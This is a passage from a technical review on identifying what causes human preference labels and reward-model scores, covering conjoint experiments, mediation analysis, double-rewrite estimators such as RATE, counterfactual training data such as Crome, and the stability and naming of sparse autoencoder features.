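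Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly described the country as a democracy or not a democracy, then asked respondents about ten of its other characteristics, including its wealth, religion, location and alliances. Among respondents who read the basic version, the label changed beliefs about all ten. For example, they thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. We would expect this if people know which characteristics tend to go together in real countries and use the label to infer the others.

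Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract didn't help. Specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but not about religion or wealth. A story in which chance determined the type of government worked best. In it, a gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president survived and democracy continued, or the president died and the army took over. In every version, people were less willing to use force against a democracy, so the original conclusion held in this case.

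The same problem arises with AI responses whenever annotators can't check a feature. Suppose the annotators in the two-factor example can't tell which response is correct, so they assume that the longer one is correct in 80% of pairs. They choose a longer response 95% of the time if they believe it is correct and 25% of the time if they don't. Overall, they choose the longer response 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81% of the time, and the effect of length is 62 points instead of 20. Length affects the labels in both cases. A developer who wants to predict how padding would affect these annotators' labels needs the 62-point effect, while one who wants to know whether people value length itself needs the 20-point effect.

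### Separating the inference from the direct effect

One way to measure the effect of the inference is to run the experiment twice, once with correctness hidden and once with it shown. In the example, showing correctness reduces the effect of length from 62 points to 20, and the 42-point difference is due to inference. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) studies designs of this kind, which provide or withhold information about a second attribute.

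But this difference can be misleading when the attributes interact. Suppose length adds 40 percentage points to a correct response's chance of winning and nothing to an incorrect one's. When correctness is hidden, annotators assume that 90% of responses are correct, whatever their length, so the effect of length is 36 points. When correctness is shown and half the responses are correct, the effect is 20 points. The effect falls by 16 points even though length never changed anyone's belief about correctness.

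Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, solve this problem by measuring the inferences in a separate experiment. They recruited about 4,500 people and had them judge candidates for mayor. Some chose between candidates whose party they could see, and others chose without seeing the party. The remaining people made no choices and instead guessed each candidate's party. Leaving out the averages over other attributes and respondents' traits, the central quantity is

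α(t, t′) = Σ P(choose candidate | race t, party m) · P(guess party m | race t′)

where the sum covers the parties. This is the chance that people choose a candidate of race t if they hold the beliefs about party that they would hold for race t′. The indirect effect of race changes only t′, and the direct effect changes only t.

The length example works the same way, with correctness in place of party. The longer response wins 81% of the time when people hold their usual beliefs about longer responses. If they instead held their beliefs about shorter ones, it would win 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 25% = 39% of the time, so the indirect effect is 81 − 39 = 42 points. The shorter response would win 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 5% = 61% of the time if people held their beliefs about longer ones, so the direct effect is 81 − 61 = 20 points.

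Aklin and colleagues found that people guessed that 70% of the Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 30% of the white ones. Race affected choices much more through these guesses than directly. The guesses helped non-white candidates among Democratic respondents and hurt them among Republicans. Political experience, however, helped candidates almost entirely through its direct effect. Among Democratic respondents, the effect of experience changed when the researchers showed the candidate's party, so anyone who only compared the two choice experiments might have wrongly concluded that experience mattered because it suggested a party.

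This split requires assumptions beyond randomisation. Aklin and colleagues assume that people who draw different inferences don't otherwise differ in their preferences, once the analysis accounts for traits such as age and ideology. They also assume that being told a candidate's party has the same effect as guessing it. To test these assumptions, they used α(t, t) to predict how often people would choose each kind of candidate without seeing the party, and compared the predictions with the actual choices. Many predictions were accurate, but the method overestimated the total effect of race among Democratic respondents, for example. After a correction for such errors, the indirect effects of race were smaller but generally still statistically significant.

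### Attention and salience

Describing something by a few attributes can also change how much weight people give them. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model a choice as a weighted sum of attributes in which the weights add up to 1. If an experiment shows only some of the attributes that matter in real life, people spread all their attention over those, and each effect on their evaluations grows by a factor of

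1 / (total real-life weight of the attributes shown)

If the attributes shown carry 40% of the weight in real life, the experiment makes their effects 2.5 times too large.

Under the model, effects shrink as researchers add attributes. Fu and Li found this pattern for gender across 67 existing experiments on candidate choice. In their own experiment with 1,200 Americans, the effect of gender was 0.15 when profiles showed only gender and age, 0.03 with six attributes, and slightly negative with eight or ten. Inference could also explain the pattern, and these results don't separate the two explanations. People who see only gender and age may use gender to guess a candidate's policies, and they have less reason to do so when the profile states a tax policy.

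Fu and Li also argue that people give an attribute more weight when the options differ sharply on it, which could even reverse the sign of another attribute's effect. They reanalysed an experiment that described hotel rooms using 4 to 22 attributes. As the number of attributes changed, the effects of the view and the internet connection were stable, but those of minor features such as the pillows changed sign. Few of the estimates were statistically significant, so some of these reversals may be noise.

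### Randomising the features of AI responses

Researchers could present AI responses as profiles in a table, with entries such as "accurate" and "400 words". But people told that a response is accurate may give accuracy far more weight than if they had to find the errors themselves. The results would then be a poor guide to ordinary preference labels.

A more realistic experiment would show people full responses that a system wrote to randomly drawn specifications, such as 150 or 300 words, with or without a factual error. Random assignment identifies the effect of the specification. It identifies the effect of length only if the word target changes nothing else that matters to annotators, and a system asked for 300 words may well add useful detail. The study of legal documents described earlier had the same difficulty. Rewriting an existing response instead of generating a new one might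 keep more of the content fixed, but the same condition applies.

Some combinations of attributes can't occur. The immigration experiment excluded doctors without a college education, and Hainmueller and colleagues note that researchers can't estimate effects involving excluded profiles without further assumptions. A one-sentence answer with five worked examples is similarly implausible, so researchers can measure the effect of worked examples only in answers long enough to include them.

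### Language models as respondents

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, and language models could answer the same questions cheaply. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this by replicating six published conjoint studies, with 13 experimental setups. They gave each simulated respondent a real participant's demographic traits and the comparisons that participant had judged. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama.

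| What Hung and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute value appears in the chosen profiles | Every model passed in every setup |
| Direction of each attribute's effect | Usually correct, or close to the 70% threshold |
| Size of each effect | Often wrong by more than 5 points on average |
| Choices of individual people | No model passed in any setup tested |

The success in the top row means little, because a respondent with no preferences could also pass. Suppose an attribute has two equally common values and an effect of 5 points. The preferred value then appears in 52.5% of the profiles that people choose. Someone who tossed a coin would produce 50%. On the distance measure that Hung and colleagues used, these results differ by about 0.02, well below their threshold of 0.3.

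The errors in effect size are more serious. A typical error could be as large as the effect itself, because the median effect in 15 widely cited conjoint experiments is also 5 points. The choice of model often changed the estimates by more than their sampling uncertainty, so researchers using different models could reach different conclusions.

Hung and colleagues deliberately used affordable models, all well behind the best available by late 2026, and newer models might do better. But the models may have seen the published results during training, which would make these tests too easy. For now, simulated respondents are useful for trying out a design before paying for human participants, but researchers still need people to make the choices to establish what causes human labels.

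## Edited responses as approximate counterfactuals

A counterfactual edit is a rewrite of an existing response, meant to change one factor and leave the others unchanged. If edits did exactly that, the difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions would be the factor's effect on the reward model, and people's choices between the versions would show its effect on labels. In practice, language models do most of the rewriting, and they also change other things.

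### What ideal pairs would identify

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, study pairs like those a perfect editor would make. Each pair contains an observation and the same observation after an intervention on at most one hidden factor, chosen at random. Researchers see both versions but don't know which factor changed. The random noise behind all the other factors stays the same. For a pair of responses, this means the second is what the first would have been with, say, a different length.

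Such pairs rule out the earlier rival account, in which the factors are concision and thoroughness. Each edit is allowed to change only one factor, but an edit that changes length and not accuracy would have to change both concision and thoroughness.

The general theorem allows any number of factors and unknown influences among them. It makes these assumptions:

- The factors are real numbers, and the functions that link noise to factors and factors to data are smooth and invertible.
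- Every intervention is perfect and targets one factor or none, and each factor is sometimes the target.
- Influences among factors never cancel exactly.

Two models then give the same distribution of pairs if and only if they have the same factors, graph and mechanisms, apart from the factors' order and scales.

With two factors, each pair consists of four numbers: accuracy and length before the edit, and accuracy and length after it. If the edit targeted length, accuracy stays the same, so the two original values and the new length determine the pair. These pairs therefore lie on one three-dimensional surface, and the pairs with edited accuracy lie on another. Any rival account must reproduce both surfaces, so it must group the pairs by target in the same way. Because the intervention is perfect, the new length is independent of everything in the original response, and the rival factor's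 new value must be too. This means the conversion between length and the rival factor can't involve accuracy, so the rival factor is length on another scale.

The theorems for separate pools needed two different interventions on each factor, but here one kind per factor is enough because researchers see the same response before and after the change. In a simulation of a robot arm pressing light switches, Brehmer and colleagues' method scored 0.97 out of 1 for separating the factors, compared with 0.34 for a similar method that assumed independent factors. Their method worked reliably for up to about ten factors. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the first assumption, and correctness may violate that assumption too.

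Rewrites also fit the second assumption poorly. An instruction to make a response a third longer is an imperfect intervention, and a language model generates much of the wording anew when it rewrites a response, so the noise doesn't stay the same.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, aim only to separate two groups of factors. They assume that both versions of an observation share exactly the same content, while a random subset of the style factors changes. Every style factor must have some chance of changing, though not necessarily alone. Content may influence style, but style may not influence content. The mixing function must again be smooth and invertible, and researchers must know how many content factors there are. An encoder g then recovers the content, up to an invertible transformation,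 if it minimises

loss = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two versions and H is the entropy of the encoder's output, which lies between 0 and 1 on each dimension. The first term is zero only if g ignores everything that ever changes between versions. The second term favours outputs that vary widely across observations, so g can't simply ignore the content too.

The choice of editor therefore determines what counts as content. If a paraphrasing model turns a correct answer into a wrong one in 1% of pairs, correctness counts as style because it sometimes changes, and an encoder that satisfied the theorem perfectly would discard it.

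Von Kügelgen and colleagues found in their image experiments that it was hard to design edits that leave specific factors unchanged. When they changed the hidden hues directly and re-rendered the scene, the learned representation still identified the type of object perfectly. When they distorted the colours of the finished image instead, the score fell to 0.42. Combining colour distortion with small crops restored it to 1.00. Editing text resembles distorting the finished image, because nobody can set a response's hidden factors directly and regenerate the text.

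### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to make the errors cancel. They want to know how an attribute W, such as positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score R. W is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response that differ only in W. The target is the average treatment effect:

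ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

Taking the same average over only the responses that already have the attribute gives the effect on the treated (ATT), and taking it over only those that lack the attribute gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The two can differ, since making a helpful answer unhelpful may have a larger effect than making an unhelpful one helpful.

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute would mix its effect with that of everything correlated with it. Comparing each response with one rewrite has a less obvious flaw, which is that the rewrite can change other attributes too. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if starting with a vowel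 had lowered the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

The method, RATE, compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value w, the estimated effect for one response is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

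Averaging the first expression gives the ATT and averaging the second gives the ATU. The ATE is their average, weighted by how many responses are of each kind.

Suppose the attribute adds 1.0 to a response's score, and the first rewrite also fixes typos, which adds 0.4. A response without the attribute scores 3.0. Its first rewrite adds the attribute and fixes the typos, so it scores 4.4, and the single-rewrite estimate is 4.4 − 3.0 = 1.4. The second rewrite removes the attribute but keeps the typos fixed, so it scores 3.4, and the double-rewrite estimate is 4.4 − 3.4 = 1.0. Another response has the attribute and scores 4.0. Its first rewrite removes the attribute and fixes the typos, so it scores 3.4, and the single-rewrite estimate is 4.0 − 3.4 = 0.6. Its second rewrite restores the attribute and scores 4.4, so the double-rewrite estimate is again 1.0.

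Now suppose that adding the attribute also lengthens the response, that removing it shortens the response, and that the extra length is worth 0.5.

| Side effects of rewriting | Single rewrite, attribute added | Single rewrite, attribute removed | Double rewrite, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes typos (0.4) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fixes typos (0.4) and changes length (0.5) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

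If typos were the only source of error, single rewrites would give the right average when half the responses had the attribute, but 0.76 when 80% did. If the rewrites also differ in length, double rewrites give 1.5 in both directions, so agreement between the directions isn't evidence that an estimate is correct. To find this error, researchers have to compare the lengths of the two rewrites.

### When the errors cancel

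Reber and colleagues prove that RATE works under two assumptions. They divide a response into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes, and features ξ that it might change. The first assumption is that a rewrite draws new values of ξ from the same distribution whichever way it changes W. The second is that the reward is a sum,

R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

so that ξ doesn't interact with the attribute or with Z. Both rewrites then have the same expected value of R₂, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z), the effect of the attribute. If the responses are also an independent sample that includes both kinds, and the rewards are bounded, the estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased. Their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

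The length example breaks the first assumption. The second fails if, for example, fixing typos raises the score by 0.4 in a response with the attribute but by only 0.1 in one without it. An attribute that adds 1.0 to the score of the original, misspelt responses would then add 1.3 to the score of the corrected ones, and RATE's estimate would be 1.3. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a valid estimate.

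Their published examples include one error that cancels and one that doesn't. In the first, a chatbot had replied that it didn't understand the term "task rabbit". GPT-4o was asked only to make this reply more positive, but it also explained what the service does, and the score from the reward model ArmoRM rose from 0.077 to 0.108. A second rewrite made the tone negative again but kept the explanation, and it scored 0.094. The two rewrites differ by 0.014, less than half the 0.031 difference between the original and the first rewrite, because both rewrites answer the question.

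In the second example, GPT-4o made a response more negative by changing a statement of what a criminal justice degree can do into one of what it cannot do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite reversed the change. Both rewrites changed the factual claim along with the sentiment, so the double-rewrite difference of 0.070 may have little to do with tone.

Some attributes don't suit some responses. For example, a rewrite meant to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes contained the phrase "frustratingly square".

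### Tests of RATE and what it measures

To test RATE's accuracy, Reber and colleagues needed attributes whose true effects they knew. For example, whether a film review begins with a vowel should not affect a reward model's score. As they added typos to a larger share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

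They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its score, which should also be close to zero. They resampled roughly 9,000 film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and RATE's estimate hardly moved. At the last step, length and sentiment were perfectly correlated, which violates positivity, so no analysis of the original texts alone could have separated their effects. Rewriting can separate them because it creates the missing combinations, such as short positive reviews.

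In a third test, which used 5,148 responses, helpfulness should have had a positive effect on ArmoRM's scores. As Reber and colleagues made helpful responses more complex, the naive estimate of this effect grew, while RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant. Such tests are affordable, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

On several leading reward models of the time, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One model trained to reduce such biases improved less on length than it appeared to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

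All these results concern score causes. Annotators never see the rewrites, so RATE can't establish that length, or anything else, caused the labels. A reward model that ignored length would get an estimate of zero even if it were trained on labels from the annotators in the two-factor example, who favour longer answers. A large estimate might reflect only a correlation between length and labels that the reward model learned from its training data.

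RATE reports only an average, whereas *DynaCF* (2026) measures sensitivity one pair at a time. It rewrites the preferred response with plainer formatting, wording or tone, and leaves the rejected response alone. If m is the original gap in score and m′ the gap after the edit, it records

margin change = |m − m′|, and a flip if m′ < 0

For example, if the preferred response scores 3.0, its edited version 2.2 and the rejected response 2.5, the margin changes by 0.8 and the preference flips. Because this compares an original with a single rewrite, a score change caused by fixing typos would also count as sensitivity to style. A pair with no valid edit gets a sensitivity of zero, so a zero can mean that the reward model was stable or that the pair could not be tested.

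### Labels assigned by construction

Edited responses can also serve as training data. Srivastava and colleagues use them in a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of pairs to an ordinary preference dataset. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality or relevance. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred, without asking annotators.

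For the second kind of pair, Crome takes two answers and attaches an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant any more, so it labels the pair a tie. Each tie adds this term to the training loss, where Δ is the gap between the two scores:

−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The term is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The pairs can include an answer and its edited version. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the tie discourages the model from rewarding the extra length by itself. Developers therefore don't have to list the features the model should ignore.

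Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the edits. They kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain. The table gives accuracy for models that are built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and read both responses together. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing responses to other prompts.

| Test | Standard model | RRM | Crome |
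|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out labels | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety questions | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

The last test, reWordBench, changes RewardBench questions in ways that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 transformations. With Bradley-Terry reward models, Crome's average gain over RRM on RewardBench was smaller, at 2.0 points, and it did 3.3 points worse on the hard chat questions.

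The tie pairs contributed to these results, since Crome did worse on both benchmarks without them than with any type of tie pair tested. Ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties paired the better answer with a rewrite of the worse one that kept the worse answer's style but matched the better answer's content.

Crome's lead over RRM also depended on the rewriting model. When the smaller, open Gemma 3 27B named the attributes and wrote the edits, the lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the remaining lead as evidence that Crome's strength comes from its causal method. But the drop suggests that much of the original gain depended on the stronger language model's ability to identify what makes an answer good.

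Crome stipulates what causes quality. A language model chooses the attributes, and by definition the better version wins and irrelevant answers tie. Annotators might disagree with any of these choices. If the effects of correctness and length are additive, annotators in the two-factor example would choose the longer of two incorrect answers 72% of the time, whereas Crome's label amounts to 50%. Crome's label may be right as a statement of intended quality, but it isn't a finding about what people prefer. The experiments show that training on these stipulations makes a reward model more accurate on the benchmarks and less sensitive to rewording. They don't show that the model learned what caused the original UltraFeedback labels, which came from a language model rather than from people. It predicted those labels slightly less well than the standard model did.

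Srivastava and colleagues also prove a theorem for an idealised setting in which attributes are either present or absent, the true reward depends only on the causal attributes and their pairwise interactions, and each edit is a perfect counterfactual. In this setting, a regression that favours sparse solutions recovers the reward with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. This is false for real edits, since making an answer clearer can also make it longer, which is partly why pairs with unrelated questions are useful.

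### Searching for unknown score causes

RATE requires someone to name the attribute first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose explanations for a particular reward model's scores. Given a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, the explainer suggests specific behaviours, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". Another model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. *RewardExplainer* then trains the explainer further on pairs of passing and failing explanations.

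They tested three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. For a reward model called FsfairX, the success rates were:

| Source of explanations | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer, best version | 65% | 59% | 48% |

More than half of even the best explainer's suggestions therefore failed at least one test. Its advantage over GPT-4o held for the two other reward models.

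Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour removes some of the errors that RATE was designed to address. Suppose a behaviour has no effect on the score, but every rewrite also fixes typos, which raises the score by 0.4. Adding the behaviour and removing it then both raise the score, so the explanation fails the test. But if the rewriter also lengthens the response when adding the behaviour and shortens it when removing it, and these length changes raise and lower the score by 0.5, the score changes by +0.9 when the behaviour is added and −0.1 when it is removed. The explanation then passes even though the behaviour has no effect on the score.

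The choice of responses may also inflate the success rates. Quirks in wording may partly explain why one response scored lower than the other, so almost any rewrite could raise the lower score or reduce the higher one. The success rate of random edits would show how large this effect is.

In one published example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed explanation was that the reward model favoured answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was confused and implied that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but it also supplied a correct answer that had been missing. The edit to the other response moved the statement that cattle can't fly from the beginning to the end, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This is much better evidence for the explanation, because the response contained the correct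 answer both before and after the edit. Two language models gave the edits average quality scores above 9 out of 10 in a check on 50 pairs, but a high average doesn't rule out errors like the one in the first edit.

He and colleagues identified six suspect patterns in 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They then rewrote rejected responses to add these patterns, kept the original preferred responses as winners, and trained the reward model on the new pairs. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted edits account for 2.5 of the 8.5 points. Some of these patterns may be worth rewarding, since precise statements of uncertainty are valuable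 when the numbers are accurate.

### Showing edited pairs to people and models

To compare what causes reward model scores with what causes human labels, researchers can show the same edited pairs to reward models and people. People shouldn't have to compare an original with a rewrite, because they may prefer rewrites in general. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people judged 100 pairs of grammar corrections and reached a consensus on only 50. Among the consensus pairs where one correction rewrote the sentence and the other didn't, people favoured the rewrite 83.3% of the time, and language models acting as judges favoured it 66.7% of the time. These percentages come from few cases.

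The study also suggests that agreement among the models is a useful sign that a comparison is easy. The majority of three model judgements matched the human consensus in 24 of 31 cases (77.4%) when the judgements were unanimous, and in 11 of 19 (57.9%) when they split two to one.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied RATE's double rewriting to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and took the majority vote. They gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three language models acting as judges.

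On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for lists, which both people and models liked. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models favoured the edited version much more often than people did. These edits therefore affected the models' scores differently from how they affected human choices.

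Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the votes. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the edited version, a majority of three chooses it 65% of the time, and two separate panels of three would disagree 46% of the time. If each person has a 90% chance, the panels would disagree only 5% of the time. Comparing a second human panel with the first would show how much of the 39.4% is specific to reward models.

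Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual pairs. The reward models chose the more agreeable response about as often as people did, but in a later comparison using the same kind of pairs, the models and people disagreed on 40.6% of them. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%. The language model judges differed even on average, choosing the more agreeable response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

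Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. People's preference for lists was stronger in the edited pairs than in the training data, while their preference for jargon was weaker. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Confounding could also explain the jargon result, if experts who use technical terms tend to give better answers. The prompts and the people also differed between the two sets of pairs, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

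The human choices are closer to evidence about what causes labels than a reward model's scores can be, but they measure the effect of the whole edit. In one example, an edit lengthened a short sentence about the benefits of exercise by adding advice to jog or cycle for 30 minutes a day, so it added information as well as length. People may also infer accuracy from length or jargon when they can't check it, as in the conjoint experiments.

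Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on edited pairs. They chose pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Before retraining, the models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and agreeable responses less often. People did not judge the new training pairs, and some might have preferred a rejected response after a list was added to it.

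## When a factor may be called causal

Researchers who find that a feature predicts choices, or that an edit changes them, often report results such as "annotators reward clarity". Such a result comes from a column in a regression or an instruction to a rewriting model. The claim is justified only if "clarity" correctly names what the researcher measured, and if making a response clearer is a definite change with a definite effect on people's choices.

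### A name is a separate hypothesis

Even if one of the identifiability theorems applied perfectly to preference data, the recovered factors would have no names. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that identifiability concerns which structure the evidence can recover, not which entities exist. If the theorem recovers factors only as a group, the individual factors don't have stable meanings to name, because a mixture of them would fit the data equally well.

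A language model usually proposes a factor's name after reading examples with high values, and the name can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data. A standard description of one feature was "third-person singular verbs", although the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The description fitted the examples because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but new texts based on the description did not activate the feature.

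A plausible description is weak evidence even when it scores well on automatic tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied such tests to autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which are unlikely to contain interesting features, and the results still looked meaningful. A better test is to write new texts that fit the description but not its closest alternatives, and other texts that fit only the alternatives. For "clarity", the alternatives might be short sentences, headings and a confident tone.

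A feature with a good name can also fail to activate on much of what the name covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its known examples. They gave a language model texts that activated a feature, without describing the feature, and asked for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features that scored high for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it.

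Only about 6% of the well-described features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that didn't activate reliably on short extracts. Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders. One known cause of low sensitivity is a narrower feature that already covers part of the same concept. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra when a separate feature covers algebra.

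Low sensitivity can mislead a study of preferences. Suppose a feature called "refusal" activates only on curt refusals, so the study counts polite refusals as responses without the feature. The feature's coefficient then measures how people react to curt refusals compared with all other responses, including polite refusals. A researcher might conclude that people dislike being refused when they mainly dislike curtness.

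### Whether the same features return

Someone who names a feature also assumes that it reflects the data rather than chance effects of one training run. Paulo and Belrose tested this assumption by changing only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Three later papers tested it in other ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds and estimated how often each feature reappeared (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Lim, Dasari and colleagues varied how many features could be active at once (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

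| Study | Language model | What varied | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | The average feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | Seed, with 64, 128 or 256 active features | 64%, 56% and 3% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Data, with 5 or 50 million tokens | 2% and 29% |

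The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different rules for deciding when two features match. But they show that recurrence depends heavily on training settings, so nobody can assume it for a new autoencoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, as a group, the features that rarely reappear span much the same lower-dimensional space in every run, so they are not just noise. Each run divides that space differently, much as accuracy and length could be replaced with concision and thoroughness in the earlier example. Removing these unstable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstructions much less than removing stable ones.

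Features that match between runs can still be somewhat rotated relative to each other. The three 2026 papers generally counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. If accuracy and length were perpendicular directions of equal size, thoroughness would lie at 45 degrees to both, with a cosine of 0.71, so a run that found thoroughness would count as having found accuracy. In practice, most matches seem closer. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched features in two of their three settings.

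Similar performance doesn't guarantee similar features either. Ghosh and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed its input nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, although only 2% of its features met their strict criterion. In one loosely matched pair, the smaller run's feature concerned medical topics and the larger run's concerned mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features should agree as the data grow, but the proof assumes that the features are identifiable, so it can't be used to show that they are.

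Movva and colleagues' autoencoders had only 32 features, so these rates don't carry over to their results. But retraining such a small network with several seeds takes little compute, and a feature that supports a claim about annotators should reappear in most runs. For large autoencoders, Lim and colleagues predict a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run, which takes less compute than retraining. Their method ranks a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time.

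A feature that appears in every run can still be mislabeled. If correct responses are nearly always longer, the same mixture of correctness and length may appear in every run and be labeled as only one of them.

### Properties that can change in several ways

Some properties have an accurate name but no single effect. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical example in which one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of the two is high. People with high LDL and low HDL have an 80% risk of heart disease, and those with low LDL and high HDL have a 10% risk, compared with 48% in the whole population. Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could therefore raise or lower their risk, depending on how a doctor does it. A randomised trial of one drug would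 give a single number, with no sign that another drug could have had the opposite effect.

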